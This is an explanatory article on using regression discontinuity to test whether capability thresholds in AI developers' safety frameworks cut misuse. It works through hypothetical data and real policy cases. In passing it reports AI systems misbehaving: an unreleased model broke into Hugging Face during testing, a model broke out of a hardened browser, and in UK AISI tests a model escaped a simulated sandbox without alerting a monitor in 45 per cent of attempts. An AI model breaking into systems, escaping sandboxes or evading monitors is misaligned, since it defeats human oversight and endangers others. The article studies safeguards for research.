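# Testing Whether AI Capability Thresholds That Trigger Safeguards Change Outcomes: Regression Discontinuity with Discrete Evaluation Scores

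## Capability thresholds, safeguards and the idea of comparing cases at a cutoff

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in domains where a capable model could do great damage, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It is hard to tell whether the safeguards change outcomes, such as how often people succeed in misusing a model, because the models that have them are also more capable. Regression discontinuity (RD) is a statistical method for this kind of problem. It estimates the effect of a treatment by comparing cases just below and just above a cutoff on a score, assuming that these cases are nearly alike except for the treatment.

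### Evaluations and if-then commitments

Developers run capability evaluations to test what a model can do in a dangerous domain. A common evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores it by the number it solves. A model can score low because it lacks the capability or because the test failed to bring it out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, therefore makes the use of evaluations conditional on sufficient elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

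The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "if-then commitments" for the conditional promises attached to evaluations. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), such commitments are attractive because they fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when the capability will arrive. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas most of the others describe the dangerous ability in words.

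OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these thresholds are typically worded. Its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry describes a model that gives people with only basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires security controls for such a model, as well as safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

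The release of Claude Opus 4 is an example of what can change after a safeguard trigger, the decision to switch on stronger protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed those protections. Classifiers began screening the model's inputs and outputs in real time and blocking a narrow class of information about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic used a bug bounty and other monitoring to find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that systematically get around the guardrails. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could run without any safeguards. One control limited how fast data could leave the secure systems, so that a file as large as a frontier model would be slow to steal. Anthropic had released all its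 earlier models under the weaker ASL-2 Standard, which relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and on defences against opportunistic theft.

Both companies have since moved to change these documents. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' frameworks, records that Anthropic announced it was replacing its hard unilateral commitments, as a class, with ones it considered more realistic. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced the decision to two events: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and a forthcoming model named Astra looked close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying its thresholds two weeks later, when it designated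 Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical level and attached stronger safeguards to its release.

Thresholds also vary much between companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same cyber ability can count as High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI considers what the model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm to expect. Companies also often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

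Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain, and they note that there are few outside assessments of compliance and no standardised external audit. Even a perfect audit would establish only that a developer had done what it promised, and not whether the promise had any effect on how often misuse occurred.

### Why safeguarded and unsafeguarded models are hard to compare

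Comparing misuse of models with and without stronger safeguards does not isolate the safeguards' effect, because developers add safeguards when a model is more capable, and capability itself affects misuse. A model that writes better attack code is more useful to an attacker who gets past its defences. Safeguarded models could therefore show as much successful misuse as their less capable predecessors, or more, even if the safeguards stopped most of the misuse they were meant to stop.

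The error can also be in the opposite direction, since a newer model may have better safety training for reasons unrelated to any threshold. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose OpenAI model with the safeguards for High cyber capability. OpenAI reports that it resists jailbreaks somewhat better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, the main baseline. But the two models differ in many ways besides the cyber safeguards, so that gain is not a measure of the safeguards' effect.

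Statisticians state the difficulty with potential outcomes. Let the outcome be the percentage of misuse attempts that succeed against a model. Model $i$ then has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, the percentage if the stronger safeguards are on, and $Y_i(0)$, the percentage if they are off. The effect of the safeguards on that model is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. If $T_i$ equals 1 for a model with the safeguards and 0 for a model without them, the outcome that actually comes about is

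$$Y_i = T_i\,Y_i(1) + (1 - T_i)\,Y_i(0).$$

So the data contain one potential outcome per model, and the other has to come from somewhere else. Taking it from the other group of models is what the obvious comparison does, and a line of algebra shows the cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid T_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid T_i = 0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid T_i = 1]}_{\text{effect on safeguarded models}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_i(0) \mid T_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_i(0) \mid T_i = 0]}_{\text{selection bias}}.$$

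The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and the bar means "among models with". The selection bias is the difference in average outcomes that would exist between the two groups if no model had the stronger safeguards. In a randomized experiment it is zero on average, because random assignment doesn't depend on capability. A capability threshold assigns safeguards based on capability, so the bias need not be zero.

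### A hypothetical data set of 24 models

In a hypothetical example, a capability evaluation has 20 tasks, and stronger safeguards apply to all models that solve at least 14 tasks and to no others. There are 24 models, four at each score from 11 to 16. The outcome is the percentage of a fixed set of misuse attempts that succeed against each model. Let $x$ be the score minus 14, so that the safeguards begin at $x = 0$.

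| Tasks solved | $x$ | Models | Stronger safeguards | Mean percentage of misuse attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −3 | 4 | no | 20 |
| 12 | −2 | 4 | no | 23 |
| 13 | −1 | 4 | no | 26 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | yes | 18 |
| 15 | 1 | 4 | yes | 20 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | yes | 22 |

The rate of successful misuse averages 23 per cent across the twelve models without the safeguards and 20 per cent across the twelve with them. Judged by the difference in means alone, the safeguards lower the rate by 3 percentage points, which would be a small benefit for a large engineering effort.

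Row by row, however, misuse rises by 3 points with each additional task below the cutoff and by 2 points with each additional task above it. It falls by 8 points between 13 and 14 tasks, where the safeguards begin.

### The jump at the cutoff

RD turns that fall into an estimate. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, date the method to a 1960 paper by Thistlethwaite and Campbell, who wanted to test causal hypotheses where random assignment was unavailable. The method requires a score for every case, known as the running variable, a cutoff value of that score, and a rule that gives the treatment to cases on one side of the cutoff and withholds it from the rest. Researchers have to know the rule from the start and cannot choose a promising cutoff after looking at the data.

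Cattaneo and Titiunik describe an application to Head Start, an American social services programme. In 1965 the country's 300 or so poorest counties got help writing applications for its funding, which put the cutoff at a poverty rate of 59.1984 per cent. In 2007 Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality in counties just above and just below that cutoff, because a difference between all the counties that got help and all those that did not would mostly have reflected differences in poverty. A county at 59.3 per cent and a county at 59.1 per cent are about equally poor, but only the first got help.

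Let $X_i$ be the running variable and $c$ the cutoff. The rule assigns treatment ($T_i = 1$) if $X_i \ge c$ and no treatment ($T_i = 0$) otherwise. If every case follows the rule, the probability of treatment jumps from zero to one at $c$, and the design is a sharp RD. If crossing the cutoff changes the probability by less than that, the design is a fuzzy RD. The 24 models in the example form a sharp design because we assume that they all follow the rule, but real developers decide less mechanically.

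Sorting cases this strictly has an awkward consequence. No model with 13 tasks has the safeguards and no model with 14 lacks them, so at no score do both kinds of model exist. An assumption has to bridge the gap. The standard one is continuity: the two curves $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(0) \mid X_i = x]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(1) \mid X_i = x]$, which give the average potential outcomes at each score, have no break at $x = c$. The standard theory also takes the score to vary continuously, and it needs cases to exist close to the cutoff. Under these conditions the average effect for cases at the cutoff is

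$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid X_i = c] = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

where $\mu_+$ is the limit of the average observed outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, and $\mu_-$ is the limit from below. The middle expression is the quantity of interest, which we can't observe directly, but we can estimate the right side from data. The two expressions are equal if neither the treated nor the untreated curve has a break at $c$. Every observed outcome above the cutoff is a $Y_i(1)$, so the limit from above is the limit of the treated curve, which equals that curve's value at $c$ if it has no break there. By the same reasoning, the limit from below equals the untreated curve's value at $c$.

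Continuity is a weaker assumption than it may sound. It allows capability to affect misuse a great deal, and models that score 11 to differ greatly from models that score 16. It rules out a second cause of misuse that starts or stops at the cutoff. Suppose developers also restricted access to paying customers for models that scored 14 or higher. Misuse would then drop at 14 even without the safeguards, and the jump would combine the two effects. Or suppose some developers, seeing a model reach 14, could arrange for it to score 13 instead. The models just below the cutoff would then include some that were deliberately placed there. Cattaneo and Titiunik treat such precise control over the score as the most important threat to any RD design.

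Back to the 24 models. From above, the answer is simple: models at $x = 0$ have the safeguards and average 18, and the upper line, $18 + 2x$, also gives 18 there. From below, the answer takes a small extrapolation. The three lower means lie on the line $29 + 3x$, and extending that line one step to $x = 0$ gives 29. That is the estimate of how much misuse would succeed against models with 14 tasks if they lacked the safeguards. The RD estimate is therefore

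$$18 - 29 = -11.$$

The safeguards cut successful misuse by 11 percentage points at the cutoff, nearly four times the plain difference in means. Comparing only the scores on either side of the cutoff, 18% misuse at 14 tasks and 26% at 13, gives a reduction of 8 points. This understates the effect because models that complete 14 tasks are more capable, and each additional task raises misuse by 3 points.

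The earlier decomposition explains why the plain difference understates the effect. If the lower line continued to $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, the models with safeguards would have averaged 32 per cent without them, the mean of 29, 32 and 35. Their actual average is 20 per cent, so the effect is −12 points. Selection bias is the difference between 32 per cent and the weaker group's 23 per cent, or +9 points. The two add up to the plain difference of −3 points. This calculation needs a stronger assumption than RD does, because it extends the line two tasks beyond the cutoff and assumes it stays straight.

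The estimate of −11 applies to models that solve 14 tasks. It is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether 14 is a sensible cutoff, but it is not much help in judging whether the same safeguards would hold on a model that solves 19. Even at 14 tasks, the estimate depends on a straight line through three points, and it has no standard error, so readers cannot tell how large a jump chance alone could produce.

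Two searches, one of preprints since 2024 and one of the wider web, found no published study that applies RD to capability scores and deployment outcomes. The closest match was a freeCodeCamp programming tutorial about a product that sends each user query to a cheap or a premium language model, depending on whether a confidence score falls above or below 0.85. As with capability thresholds, a naive comparison of the two groups is misleading, because the premium model gets the harder queries by design, while a query scored 0.849 hardly differs from one scored 0.851. But a busy product can collect thousands of queries close to the cutoff, each with its own decimal score. There are far fewer frontier models, and a 20-task test can give each of them only one of 21 scores.

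## Whether a score really decides the safeguards

The 24 models in the hypothetical example get their safeguards by a mechanical rule. RD can also work with a looser rule, as long as every model has a recorded score, the developer fixed the cutoff before seeing the scores, and the probability of getting the safeguards jumps at the cutoff. A researcher can look for the scores and the cutoff in the developer's documents, and can check for the jump by plotting the share of models with safeguards at each score.

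OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they decided whether to strengthen safeguards in 2025 and 2026. In the main cases, staff weighed several kinds of evidence against a threshold written in words, and they strengthened the safeguards before deciding whether the threshold had been met.

### How OpenAI decided on Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The threshold doesn't define "many", "hardened" or "novel" numerically.

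On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Without waiting for a firmer verdict, it tightened network and tool access, added monitoring to all agentic uses of Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

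On 1 September, OpenAI concluded more firmly that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra took control of the target software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence together. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

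Astra received a score on ExploitBench, but the announcement names no score at which a model becomes Critical. The second test has 20 tasks, like the hypothetical one, but OpenAI built it while assessing Astra, so there was no earlier cutoff to apply. The stricter controls began 25 days before the designation, because of doubt about the threshold.

A developer could account for uncertainty with a usable rule. Suppose evaluators gave each model an estimated score with a margin of error, and safeguards applied whenever the top of the range reached 14. A model with an estimate of 12 and a margin of 3 would get them, while a more thoroughly tested model with an estimate of 13 and a margin of 0.5 would not. The top of the range could be the running variable, because safeguards would switch on exactly when it reached 14, whereas they would seem to follow no clear rule if plotted against the estimate.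 Developers who say they "cannot rule out" a capability are reasoning in a similar way, but they don't give a number that could be used like this.

OpenAI had a second reason to strengthen protections that summer, because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Astra had no part in the incident, but OpenAI responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks and hardening its training systems. OpenAI had also been strengthening its cyber safeguards at every launch since February. We therefore can't credit the designation alone with Astra's better results in safety tests.

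### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In explaining why it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

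When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic applies the safeguards as a precaution, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed a release under the weaker ASL-2 Standard if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so Anthropic had to justify using weaker safeguards. This is sensible if the potential harm is a biological attack, but it means that safeguards start somewhere below the threshold, at a point that depends on how much doubt the company will accept. A plot of safeguards against capability may therefore show a gradual rise, whereas regression discontinuity needs a jump.

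In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold, according to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic explained that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A safety team's preference for the newest test conflicts with regression discontinuity, which requires every model to have taken the same test. The tests had changed even under the earlier policy. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes a 2024 admission that the company had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy and that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques.

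In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its policy required an analysis of misalignment risks from any model that crossed the threshold. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 therefore received much of what the threshold was supposed to trigger, which a comparison of models above and below the formal threshold would miss.

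Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later and loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Each threshold now comes with measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and measures that it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to follow alone. The recommendations are mostly for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels to describe its present protections, but it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future protections. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps this structure, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

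For the least demanding biological and chemical threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. If all its new leading models have these protections, there will be no models of similar ability without them for comparison. At higher thresholds, the requirement is "a strong argument", which a researcher cannot easily code as on or off.

### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to a numerical cutoff. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. The company has changed the definition twice since February.

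| Version | In force from | What counts as meeting the threshold through faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Progress in overall AI capabilities doubles; a doubling of researchers' productivity does not count |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks set to speed up further; a constant or slowing overall rate does not count |

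Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) could be read to mean that doubling researchers' output would be enough. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to compare the pace with two baselines, the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

The estimates were almost exactly at the cutoff. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report whose central estimate was just below 2, and which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had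 already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

The error in the score of 1.97 is much larger than its 0.03 distance from the cutoff of 2, so the case is less suited to RD than it looks. METR later estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. The true figure could therefore be on either side of 2. The score is also largely secret. METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. RD also needs a cutoff fixed in advance, and the July wording took effect only one week before the date METR's review refers to.

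In November, the decision no longer rested on the measured figure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents published a day apart. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, gives Anthropic's uncertain view that this model did not meet the threshold. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Including expected doublings is reasonable because the research behind an acceleration is already over by the time a benchmark trend shows it. But outside researchers can't use a forecast as a running variable if the company doesn't publish it.

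Even if the figure were precise and public, all the models that Anthropic releases in one autumn would share one value, because the factor of 2 describes the pace of the whole company's progress. Ten such models would count as one case, so RD would need many companies or many separate periods. The response can also apply to new advanced models as a group, leaving no similar models just below a cutoff that escape it. For example, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

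### One test, several tests or a tier

A researcher could use the number of tasks solved on one test, a combined score from several tests, or the tier the developer assigns to the model as the running variable. These choices allow very different analyses.

The simplest score to use is the number of tasks solved on one test. It allows a sharp or a fuzzy RD, depending on how strictly the developer follows the cutoff. All the models have to take the same test with comparable elicitation, and the test has to be hard enough that some of them fail it, because if every new model solves every task, none is near the cutoff. That last condition is getting difficult to meet, as Astra's 100 per cent on ExploitBench suggests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) also notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to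 the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

Developers usually look at several tests, and a written rule can combine them. Suppose the hypothetical developer adds a second evaluation with 10 tasks and a cutoff of 6, and applies the safeguards to any model that reaches either cutoff. Let $X_{1i}$ and $X_{2i}$ be model $i$'s scores on the two tests. The rule then has a single running variable,

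$$R_i = \max(X_{1i} - 14,\; X_{2i} - 6),$$

and the safeguards apply whenever $R_i \ge 0$. If a model had to reach both cutoffs, the minimum would replace the maximum. Either way the design is sharp. The drawback is that $R_i$ treats one task on the first test as equal to one task on the second, and nothing guarantees that they mean the same amount of capability. This doesn't affect which models get the safeguards, but it does affect the slopes that RD extends to the cutoff.

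A researcher who had only the first test's scores would see a less clear cutoff, because a model that solved 13 tasks on the first test and 7 on the second would have the safeguards despite being one task short of the first test's apparent cutoff. If the second test's scores are available, the simplest remedy is to keep only the models that solved fewer than 6 of its tasks, since their safeguards depend only on the first test. This shrinks the sample, which is a serious problem if there were only 24 models to begin with.

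Some developers already say which tests count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess High and Critical capabilities from "additional informational assessments". This narrows the search for a running variable, but a researcher would still need a cutoff for each test and the rule for combining them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and Anthropic's threshold for automated research both have an either-or structure, like the rule for $R_i$. But their inputs are judgements, so a researcher cannot calculate how far a model is from the cutoff.

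A tier is the easiest of these to find, because developers publish it. OpenAI calls a model High or Critical. Google DeepMind compares its models with Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and according to the forecasting group FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks both levels for machine-learning research as "CCL not reached". Such labels usually record the outcome of the decision rather than a coarse score. If a developer calls a model Critical at the end of the same deliberation that gives it the Critical safeguards, the tier is the same variable as $T_i$. The "jump" between tiers is then the plain difference in means, which includes selection bias and is 3 points instead of 11 in the hypothetical data.

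It would help if an independent body assigned the tiers beforehand from written criteria and the tier then determined the safeguards. But the gap between High and Critical isn't measured in any unit, such as number of tasks, so there is no slope to extend to the cutoff. Comparing neighbouring tiers means comparing models that may differ a great deal in capability. The most useful thing a developer could publish is the score used to assign the tier, along with the date it set the cutoff.

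### When the cutoff only changes the odds

Fuzzy RD is the natural design if a developer has a real cutoff but makes exceptions. It measures two jumps at the cutoff, one in the outcome and one in the share of models with the safeguards, and divides the first by the second:

$$\tau_F = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\pi_+ - \pi_-}.$$

As before, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the limits of the average outcome from above and below the cutoff. The corresponding limits for the share of models with the safeguards, which is the average of $T_i$, are $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$. In a sharp design that share jumps by 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

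Imagine a larger group of models with the same 11-point fall in misuse at 14 tasks. This time the developer makes exceptions, and the share with safeguards rises only from 0.25 to 0.85. The estimated effect is

$$\tau_F = \frac{-11}{0.85 - 0.25} = \frac{-11}{0.60} \approx -18.3.$$

Division is the right operation because the safeguards depend on the score for only 60 per cent of models at the cutoff, which statisticians call compliers. Another 25 per cent would have the safeguards even just below 14, perhaps as a precaution, and 15 per cent would lack them even above 14. Crossing the cutoff changes nothing for these two groups, so the whole fall in misuse comes from the compliers. An average fall of 11 points across all models therefore means a fall of about 18.3 points among compliers (11 ÷ 0.6).

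As before, this argument assumes continuity, and it also assumes that the mix of these groups doesn't change abruptly at the cutoff. It further requires monotonicity, which means that crossing the cutoff never removes safeguards a model would have had below it, and exclusion, which means that crossing the cutoff affects misuse only through the safeguards.

Monotonicity sounds harmless, but a cautious developer could violate it. Suppose a developer protects some models that score 13 because it hasn't studied them closely. A score of 14 triggers a full expert review, and the review occasionally concludes that a model doesn't need the protection after all. For such a model, crossing the cutoff removes the safeguards. Let 65 per cent of models gain safeguards at the cutoff, with an effect of −18 points, and let 5 per cent lose them, with an effect of −36 points in models that have them. The share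 with safeguards still jumps by 0.60, but the formula gives

$$\frac{0.65 \times (-18) - 0.05 \times (-36)}{0.60} = -16.5,$$

a smaller reduction than the safeguards produce in either group.

Exclusion is the harder assumption to defend for capability thresholds, because announcing that a model is Critical may attract skilled attackers whether or not the new safeguards are in place. If the attention alone raised successful misuse by 1 point across all models, and the measured fall was 11 points, the safeguards would have caused a fall of 12. Their effect on the compliers would be $-12/0.60 = -20$ points, and the ratio would understate it. Dividing by 0.60 turns a 1-point error in the numerator into an error of about 1.7 points in the result.

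In a fuzzy design, the estimate also applies only to compliers, the models that get safeguards if their score crosses the cutoff and not otherwise. A model protected as a precaution, like Claude Opus 4, would have safeguards on either side of the cutoff, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect on models like that. The more a developer relies on precaution, the fewer compliers there are, and the less of the safeguards' effect the estimate captures.

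If precaution goes far enough, the jump in safeguards at the cutoff, which is the denominator of the estimate, approaches zero. With a jump of only 0.05, a fall in misuse of 11 percentage points would imply an effect of −220 percentage points, which is impossible for a percentage of attempts. Such an estimate comes from dividing chance variation in the outcome, or a small violation of exclusion, by a number close to zero. If the estimated jump could easily have been −0.05 instead of 0.05, even the sign of the effect is arbitrary. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable here, but some confidence sets for fuzzy RD allow for a weak jump. If the true jump is exactly zero, the cutoff provides no information about the safeguards' effect.

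Comparing only the scores on either side of the cutoff can make a steady trend look like a jump. Suppose the cutoff is 14 tasks, and a cautious developer applies safeguards to 30 per cent of models that complete 11 tasks, 45 per cent at 12, 60 per cent at 13 and 75 per cent at 14. The share rises by 15 percentage points at every step, including the step across the cutoff. Extending the trend from the lower three scores predicts exactly 75 per cent at 14, so the jump is zero. One would expect roughly this pattern in a zone of ambiguity, where the case for safeguards grows stronger with each additional sign of capability.

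### Cutoffs that move

With so few models, a researcher will want to pool several years of data, during which the cutoffs change. Suppose half the models at each score are subject to the original cutoff of 14 tasks, and the other half to a stricter policy that applies the safeguards at 12 or more tasks. If average misuse still follows the straight lines of the example, $29 + 3x$ without the safeguards and $18 + 2x$ with them, the true effect at 14 tasks is still −11 points.

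A researcher who overlooks the second cutoff, at 12 tasks, will badly misestimate the effect of the safeguards. Average misuse is now 20 per cent at 11 tasks, 18.5 at 12 and 21 at 13, because half the models at 12 and 13 have the safeguards. The best-fitting straight line through those three averages reaches about 20.8 at 14 tasks. The actual average there is 18, so the safeguards appear to lower misuse by only 2.8 points. Fuzzy RD also gives a wrong estimate. The share of models with safeguards is 0, 0.5 and 0.5 at the three lower scores, and a straight line through those shares reaches 0.83 at 14. Dividing −2.8 by the remaining jump of 0.17 gives an effect of about −17 points. The first estimate is far too small and the second far too large because both methods fit a straight line across the break at 12.

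The remedy is to measure each model's distance from the cutoff that applied when the developer made its decision. The pooled estimate is then a weighted average of the effects at the two cutoffs, −11 points at 14 tasks and −9 points at 12, with more weight on the cutoff that has more models near it. This requires a record of which policy version governed each model and enough scores on both sides of every cutoff. In this example, only one score, 11, is below the stricter cutoff, so there is no way to estimate a slope there.

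Measuring distances this way works only if a revision moves the cutoff along the same scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. For the weapons threshold, the test in version 3.0 was whether a model could significantly help a capable team make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Since May, the test has been whether a model can replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could meet one description and fail the other, and subtracting the cutoff from its score would not put the two tests on a common scale.

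## What the treatment is and which outcomes could show its effect

Even with a fixed cutoff on a published score, a researcher would still have to establish what the developer switches on at the cutoff and choose which outcome to compare above and below it. Developers switch on many protections at once. The available outcomes are also imperfect, because models may behave differently in tests than in use, and incident counts depend on how hard people look for incidents.

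### A bundle of safeguards

To prepare Astra for release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and set a stricter limit for accounts it considered high-risk. It expanded its misuse monitoring to include more context from those accounts, and it added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also lists internal measures, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved weights, and alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it.

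In an RD analysis, $T_i = 1$ stands for all of these safeguards together. Suppose every hypothetical model that solves 14 tasks has refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, restricted access and tighter security, and no model that solves 13 has any of them. The data then can't be used to separate the effect of one safeguard from the effects of the others. Refusal training could account for the whole 11-point fall. Security for the weights almost certainly contributes nothing to it, because the outcome is the success of misuse attempts against the deployed model, which a thief who has the weights doesn't need. Measuring the value of that security would require a different outcome, such as theft of the weights.

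The safeguards in the bundle also change over time. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Recording Sol and its predecessors all as "safeguarded" would average the effects of very different treatments. Anthropic has sometimes kept the treatment more consistent between models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, that model has the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

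A model with $T_i = 0$ may still have safeguards. Sol fell short of Critical because it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing, but it already had the safeguards for High. A jump in outcomes at the Critical cutoff would therefore measure what the Critical safeguards add to the High ones. The related model GPT-5.6 Luna could not serve as an unprotected comparison either, because OpenAI rated the August versions of both models High and gave them the same safeguards.

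Refusal training also changes the model that evaluators score. A model that has learned to refuse cyber requests may refuse some of the evaluation's tasks too. If it could solve 15 tasks but refuses two of them, it scores 13 and falls on the wrong side of the cutoff. Evaluators can prevent this by scoring the model before refusal training or with refusals relaxed. Similarly, OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra reflect the model as cyber defenders can access it, not the default version.

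### An effect at one level of capability

Whatever the bundle contains, the estimate of −11 points applies only at 14 tasks. If the two lines of the example continued beyond the data, the difference between them would be

$$(18 + 2x) - (29 + 3x) = -11 - x,$$

so at 19 tasks, where $x = 5$, the safeguards would appear to prevent 16 points of misuse. But models that capable might be better at getting round the same safeguards.

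Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggest that this can happen with monitoring. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excluded the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so 45 per cent is not an escape rate for the released product. The increase over earlier models still suggests that monitoring that works at one capability level may work less well at the next.

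### Restricted access and spillovers

Restricting access changes who uses a model as well as what they can do with it. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the form anyone can use, with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and Mythos as the form for organisations that apply for access. If Mythos had fewer incidents per user, the most likely reason would be that approved security teams and biomedical researchers seldom attack anyone, not that looser safeguards are safer.

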